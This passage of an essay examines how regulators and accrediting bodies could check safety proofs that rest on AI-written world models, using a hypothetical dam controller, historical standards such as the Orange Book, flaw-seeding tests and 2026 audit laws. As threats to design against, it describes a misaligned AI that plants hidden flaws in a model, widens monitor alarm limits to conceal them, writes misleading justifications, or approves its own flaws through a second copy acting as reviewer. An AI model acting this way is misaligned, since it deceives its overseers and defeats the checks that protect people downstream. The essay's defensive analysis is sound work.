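Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most one in a million on any day. Over 30 days, this adds up to a risk of about 1 in 33,000, which is more than a month's share of the dam's yearly limit (about 1 in 122,000), though less than the full yearly limit of 1 in 10,000. If the owner renews the permission automatically, the yearly risk is the same as with a single yearly permission.

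Renewing permission helps if people learn something new before each renewal. They might inspect the cables, compare the month's records with the predictions, or have a stronger AI reread the world model. They learn nothing about the river by repeating the same proof with the same world model.

Monthly proofs also create a loophole. A controller that has to be safe only until 31 March can finish the month with a full reservoir, just before the snow melts. It meets its specification, but by then it may be too late for any controller to prevent a flood in April. So each permission should also require that, at every moment, the backup could still lower the water safely. This forces the main controller to keep the reservoir lower in spring and sell less electricity.

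### Monitors with the same blind spot

A run-time monitor compares what happens with what the world model predicted. Dalrymple and colleagues propose disabling the AI if the comparison suggests that the model is wrong. Such a monitor can catch unintentional errors in the inflow forecast within days, but one built from a sabotaged model tends to check only what that model contains.

The model without the power line predicts the water level and the position of each gate, and a monitor built from it compares these predictions with sensor readings. They match until the line fails during a flood. The monitor then correctly reports a problem, but both gates are already stuck.

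| Flaw in the world model | What a monitor built from it sees | An independent source |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out the shared power line | Gates and water behave as predicted until both gates jam | Cut the power to one motor and see whether the other still runs |
| It uses one jam rate for all water levels | The rate looks right while the water stays low | Measure the force each motor needs as the water rises |
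| It relies on a gauge that cannot show inflow above 500 | The gauge reads 500 in a great flood, as predicted | Calculate inflow from how fast the reservoir fills |

More data would not help the monitor in the first case, because monthly gate tests could take centuries to reveal a shared cause. Cutting the power to one motor could show in an afternoon whether the motors share a power line. People who know the equipment should therefore choose some of the measurements without consulting the AI that wrote the model, and keep the sensors and alarm limits for those measurements out of its control.

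False alarms from a sensitive monitor reduce the dam's output. If the monitor checks the model every hour and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, it interrupts the controller about nine times a year. If the backup then runs for a week each time, the dam spends two months a year in its less productive mode. The owner will be tempted to widen the alarm limits, and an AI asked to recommend new ones could widen exactly those that would reveal its flaw.

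### A backup that assumes less

A system needs a fallback after an alarm. Scientist AI's guardrail withholds an answer when it detects danger. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it estimates a 55% chance that a recipe produces a deadly toxin. It then estimates a 30% chance that revealing this number would cause harm, so it withholds the prediction. Bengio and colleagues caution that this rule assumes withholding is the safe option, which it isn't for a dam controller during a flood.

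Dalrymple and colleagues describe a better arrangement for self-driving cars, in which a backup takes over when the main system's assumptions fail. The backup has to meet only a smaller core of safety requirements and relies on weaker assumptions about the world. A backup for the dam could ignore electricity prices and follow one rule: keep the water two meters below the crest, and open both gates whenever it rises above that. An engineer can read this rule in a minute and write the world model for it without AI.

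Even this backup is useless if both gates have lost power. To protect against a missed common cause, the backup needs equipment that doesn't depend on the same power line, such as a separate generator or, better, a fixed spillway that water enters by itself once it reaches a certain height. The switch to the backup has to be independent too. In FERC's example, a single fault got past both the dam's control system and its backup switch.

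Some of these measures cost money only once, while others have recurring costs. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that safety work is easier to sustain if people can reuse it, because developers are tempted to cut corners when every new system carries a high "safety tax". The owner pays once for the spillway and can use the signed specification for every later controller. Someone has to trace the constants again whenever the model is revised, and keeping the top meter of the reservoir empty loses income every day, about 5% in the earlier example. But that empty meter would hold back some floodwater even if both gates jammed for an unforeseen reason.

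## What an accrediting body would have to require

The dam's owner can take such precautions or skip them to save money. If the law required a safety proof, an outside body would have to decide whether an AI-written world model and specification were a good enough basis for one. Regulators of aircraft and industrial equipment already judge safety evidence that companies write about their own products, but their rules mostly assume that the people writing it want it to be right.

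### Independence rules made for honest mistakes

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard, as a way for companies to show that aircraft software is safe. The standard sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could cause a crash. Thirty of these require independence, meaning that someone other than the author of an item verifies it. The verifier may work for the same company, and a tool may do the verifier's job.

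A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs. They must justify the claim that their method never reports a property as true when it may be false, and they must describe and justify every assumption behind a proof. The requirement to justify assumptions is the right one, since a planted flaw in a world model is a false assumption. But a saboteur can write a deliberately misleading justification, and DO-333 gives reviewers no method for detecting one.

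IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, requires assessors to be more independent where the danger is greater. An independent person may assess a system at the lowest of its four safety levels, but an independent organization must do so at the highest. The 2010 edition also calls for a security analysis if someone could foreseeably interfere with the system on purpose. That clause is mainly about people who tamper with a system, not the engineers who design it.

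None of these definitions fits AI well. Suppose one copy of an AI writes the reservoir's world model and another copy, running at a different company, verifies it. The two companies are independent, but both copies have the same blind spots, and if the AI is misaligned, they probably have the same aims. An accrediting body would need to ask who trained each AI and on what data, as well as who employs the people running it.

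### Developers as possible enemies

During the Cold War, some US military specialists started from a more pessimistic assumption. In *Computer Security*, first published in 1979, the Air Force officer Roger Schell imagined a KGB officer announcing that Soviet intelligence had penetrated the security of American computers (Schell, 2013). Schell had earlier co-written the study from which Ken Thompson took the idea of a corrupt compiler.

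Philip Myers described the threat systematically in a 1980 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Subversion: The Neglected Aspect of Computer Security*. Unlike an ordinary attacker, who exploits someone else's mistake, a subverter creates the weakness, and can do so at any stage of a system's life, from design to delivery and maintenance. Anderson's *Subversion as a Threat in Information Warfare* explains that this is so hard to defend against because people have to prove that a system contains no malicious artifice.

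The Defense Department tried to make such proof possible with its criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, which it published in 1983 and made a department standard in 1985. The table shows the main requirements of the highest class, A1, and how each could help against a dishonest developer.

| What class A1 required | How it could help |
|---|---|
| A mathematical model of the security policy, with a proof that the model is consistent | Reviewers get a precise statement of what the system must never allow |
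| A formal top-level specification, which describes mathematically what each trusted function does | Reviewers can check the design against the policy |
| A formal search for covert channels, which are hidden ways to leak information | A design can't pass just because its obvious channels are safe |
| Control over every version of the specification, code and documents | Reviewers can confirm that only the intended changes went in |
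| Trusted distribution, a set of procedures for comparing the customer's copy with the master copy | Nobody can swap the software on its way to the customer |

The formal proofs covered only the design. Developers had to show informally that the code matched the specification. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recalls that earlier drafts included a higher class, A2, which required proofs about the source code and a development team with security clearances. The final version mentioned these only as ideas for the future. So even the strictest class developers could apply for didn't require a background check on the people who wrote the system. For an AI author, the closest equivalent would be a full record of its training.

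### Why class A1 stayed almost empty

Evaluators completed 76 Orange Book evaluations between 1984 and 1998, by Lipner's figures, and only four were at class A1.

Part of the trouble was technical. Under the usual security model, users could not read files above their clearance or copy information into files with a lower classification. In 1985, John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z" that obeyed these rules and protected nothing. Whenever anyone made a request, it moved every user and file to the lowest level. The model's main theorem held for System Z because no user could read anything above their level. Specialists disagreed about whether this refuted the model, but it shows that an insecure system can satisfy a security proof when the rules don't restrict who may change security levels.

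The specification could also end up describing whatever the program did. At the System Development Corporation, which built secure military systems, the programmers departed from the design and didn't update it. Specialists then derived their formal specification from the code. An AI could derive a specification this way in minutes, so an accrediting body should ask for a dated copy of the specification from before the controller existed.

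Cost and delay probably did more damage. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. The computer company Digital came up with the idea for a secure operating system in 1981 and was still testing it with customers in late 1989, when the hardware it ran on was nearly obsolete. Lipner, who managed the project, canceled it in 1990 because too few customers wanted it. Government agencies often asked for strong security and then waived the requirement when a cheaper product was available.

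Evaluators also came to demand extensive design documents, even for the lower classes. According to Lipner, vendors wrote these to satisfy the evaluators, and the vendors' own developers didn't use them. This problem would be worse with AI, which can produce a plausible explanation for every line of a world model with almost no effort. A reviewing body therefore gains little from asking for more explanation unless it also asks for repeatable measurements.

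The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book around 1999. By then, independent researchers had shown that evaluated products resisted attack no better than unevaluated ones. Nearly all of those evaluated products were in lower classes, so the finding is weak evidence about class A1. In 2014, the US branch of the new scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost.

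The Orange Book also reserved its strongest assurance for systems with elaborate security functions, so a simple system with an excellent proof had no suitable class. An accrediting body could easily avoid this mistake. A dam's backup rule should be able to earn the highest rating even if it is simple enough for an engineer to read in a minute.

### Testing reviewers with known flaws

An accrediting body needs to know how good a review is, not just that one took place. It can measure this with flaw seeding, in which an outside team secretly inserts known flaws into a world model and counts how many the reviewers find.

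Suppose the reviewers find 8 of 10 seeded flaws, along with 12 others that were already in the file. If the other flaws are as easy to find as the seeded ones, the reviewers have found about 80% of them too. The estimated number of other flaws is

12 × 10/8 = 15,

so about 3 remain. The estimate is rough because it depends on only ten seeds. At 95% confidence, finding 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The number of remaining flaws could then be anything from 0 to 15.

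More seeds would narrow this range, but they wouldn't help if the real author hides flaws better than the seeding team does. If the reviewers find only 40% of the unseeded flaws, the 12 they found imply about 30 in all, and 18 remain. The problem is even worse if the author planted a single flaw that reviewers have a 90% chance of missing, because the estimate would still be about 3 remaining flaws, all of them honest mistakes.

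A single score can also hide a weakness. Suppose eight of ten seeded flaws are wrong numbers and two are missing connections, such as the gates' shared power line. Reviewers who find all the wrong numbers and neither missing connection score 80%, yet they may miss almost every flaw of the kind a saboteur would choose. The body should therefore score each kind of flaw separately and give the most weight to the lowest score. Each kind then needs many seeds. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers find at least 90% of missing connections, the body would need to seed 29 of them, and the reviewers would have to find every one.

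The team that plants the test flaws should try as hard as a real saboteur, with the same drawings, access to the same AI models, and a reward for each flaw that gets through. Anthropic's test of its models on known vulnerabilities was easier in this respect, because programmers had left those flaws by mistake. Even with a determined team, the measured detection rate applies only to that team's flaws and may be too optimistic for a more capable author.

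The body should also include some files with no planted flaws, so that reviewers can't get a high score by objecting to everything. Reviewers should not see earlier versions of a file until the test is over, because comparing versions would reveal every planted flaw. The body should record a digital fingerprint of the original file before altering it, to make sure that none of the flaws it planted end up at the dam.

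### What the law requires in December 2026

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York also regulate these developers, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither requires an independent audit.

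The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

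These rules are sensible, but the auditor examines only whether the developer has followed the act, including its own published safety framework, and whether its internal controls work. Nobody has to audit a world model that a customer's AI has written for a dam, even though a safety proof for the dam would depend on that model.

Two of the act's provisions come closest to dealing with sabotage. The first requires a developer's framework to cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The second requires the developer to report within 72 hours if a model deceives the developer to subvert its controls in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A model that deceives a dam's auditors, but not its own developer, may fall outside the second provision until someone gets hurt.

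Access could also be a problem. The auditor is allowed to see everything reasonably necessary, but the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and insist that the review take place on its premises. An auditor can check office procedures under these conditions, but auditing a 200,000-line world model would require running solvers, altering clauses and comparing versions, preferably on computers the developer doesn't control. The state will see even less, because no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report (DLA Piper, 2026). DLA Piper also cites a bipartisan draft bill in Congress as a sign that independent audits are under consideration elsewhere.

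OpenAI and Anthropic want independent tests of their most advanced models before release, but they are developing their own audit systems and selecting the outside evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026). It is still unclear who will set and enforce the standards. Illinois also lets developers choose their own auditors. For a safety proof, it would be better if the accrediting body chose the auditor and the applicant paid the body, so that auditors didn't depend on pleasing the companies they audit.

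Independent verification is still a proposal in the United Kingdom. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's safeguards. One is the lack of independent verification of safety claims, and another concerns safety evidence before release. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that developers now use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models only with the developers' cooperation.

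The committee wants a new regulator that could demand independent verification and block a model's release. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. For a dam, this division would prevent the AI that writes the specification from also setting the acceptable flood risk. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs he wanted an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

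The Illinois audit rules don't require a formal proof or address whether AI wrote the safety evidence. No jurisdiction appears to require a formal proof of safety for frontier AI or to have special rules for safety evidence written by AI, so an accrediting body would have to write most of its requirements from scratch.

### What an applicant should hand over

Ammann writes that a proof is worth only as much as the set of parties willing to act on it. In her example, a regulator that receives a safety case from a vendor needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the vendor's actual system. When an AI writes the world model, there are also questions about where each premise came from. The table suggests what a dam's owner should have to submit.

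| Submission | What reviewers can check with it |
|---|---|
| Digital fingerprints of the controller, world model and specification | Whether the proof is about the files in use at the dam |
| The name and version of each AI that wrote or reviewed a clause, and its training record | Whether the author and the reviewer are really different |
| Every earlier version of the files and every failed proof attempt | Which edit turned a failure into a success |
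| Raw measurements, with the names of the people who took them | Whether a constant comes from the dam or from the AI |
| Copies of the files that reviewers can run and alter | Whether the model and specification survive the reviewers' own tests |

The failed proof attempts may be the most useful item. If the verifier rejected a controller and later accepted it, reviewers can look at what changed in between. A change to the controller may just be an improvement, but if the author changed a clause about gate failures, someone should inspect the gates. A clean history doesn't prove that the author is honest, because an author that expects this scrutiny could plant its flaw before the first proof attempt.

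Companies will want to keep some of this secret. Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let a company show that a valid proof exists without revealing sensitive information. This would work well for hiding the details of a controller, but companies should not use it to hide the world model or the specification from reviewers, because then only the author of a planted flaw could see it.

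### Who checks the reviewers' AI

Reviewers will need AI to examine files this large, so somebody has to decide which AI tools they can rely on. The National Computer Security Center addressed a similar problem in its *Guidelines for Formal Verification Systems* (1989), written for companies that built the specification and proof tools developers could use to meet the Orange Book's requirements.

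That center endorsed three sets of tools, but it required versions that ran on its own mainframe system while most of the industry was moving to desktop workstations. Export controls then limited who could use the tools. Stephen Walker, who had led the campaign to create the center, complained that the center was killing the technology it should have promoted. A fixed list of approved AI models would become outdated even faster, since developers release new versions every few months.

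Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, developers have to qualify a tool if it replaces a required step and nobody checks its output. By the same logic, an accrediting body can accept a report of a flaw from any AI, however untrustworthy, if the report includes a counterexample that a simple program can check. It should rely on a report that there are no flaws only if the same version of the AI has done well in seeding tests, which measure how many deliberately planted flaws it finds.

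The body should also choose and run the reviewing models itself. If the company whose AI wrote the world model also supplied the only reviewer, a single misaligned model could write a flaw and then approve it. The body should likewise choose and run any AI that inserts the seeded flaws, because that AI could choose easy ones and make a weak reviewer look good.

### When review takes too long

By the earlier estimates, reading a 200,000-line model in small pieces and tracing its constants takes about 3,600 hours, or about six months' work for four reviewers. The dam would have to operate without the new controller during that time.

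Suppose the dam now has a 1 in 2,000 chance of overflowing each year, and the new controller would cut this to 1 in 10,000 if its world model is sound. A six-month delay then adds about a 1 in 5,000 chance of a flood that the controller would have prevented. If, as in the earlier example, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a planted flaw that would cause a flood within a year, and review catches half of such flaws, the review has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a flood, which justifies the delay. With these numbers, a review that took more than about 15 months would do more harm than good, so five years, as for Blacker, would be far too long.

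The accrediting body can save time by reviewing the world model and the specification separately from the controller, which changes more often. A dam's gates, cables and spillway stay the same for years, so reviewers can examine those two files thoroughly once and then check only the changes. When the owner wants a new controller, a proof checker can test it against the approved files in minutes or hours. Before the new controller takes over, reviewers should still look at where its plans depart from past practice.

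The Orange Book's history suggests that owners will avoid even a fast review if they can. The US government spread C2, one of the lower classes, by requiring agencies that handled national security information to use it from 1992. But buyers could do without class A1, and vendors stopped building for it. Like the C2 requirement, a legal requirement for a safety proof would need to limit waivers, or most owners would choose a cheaper controller with a weaker guarantee.
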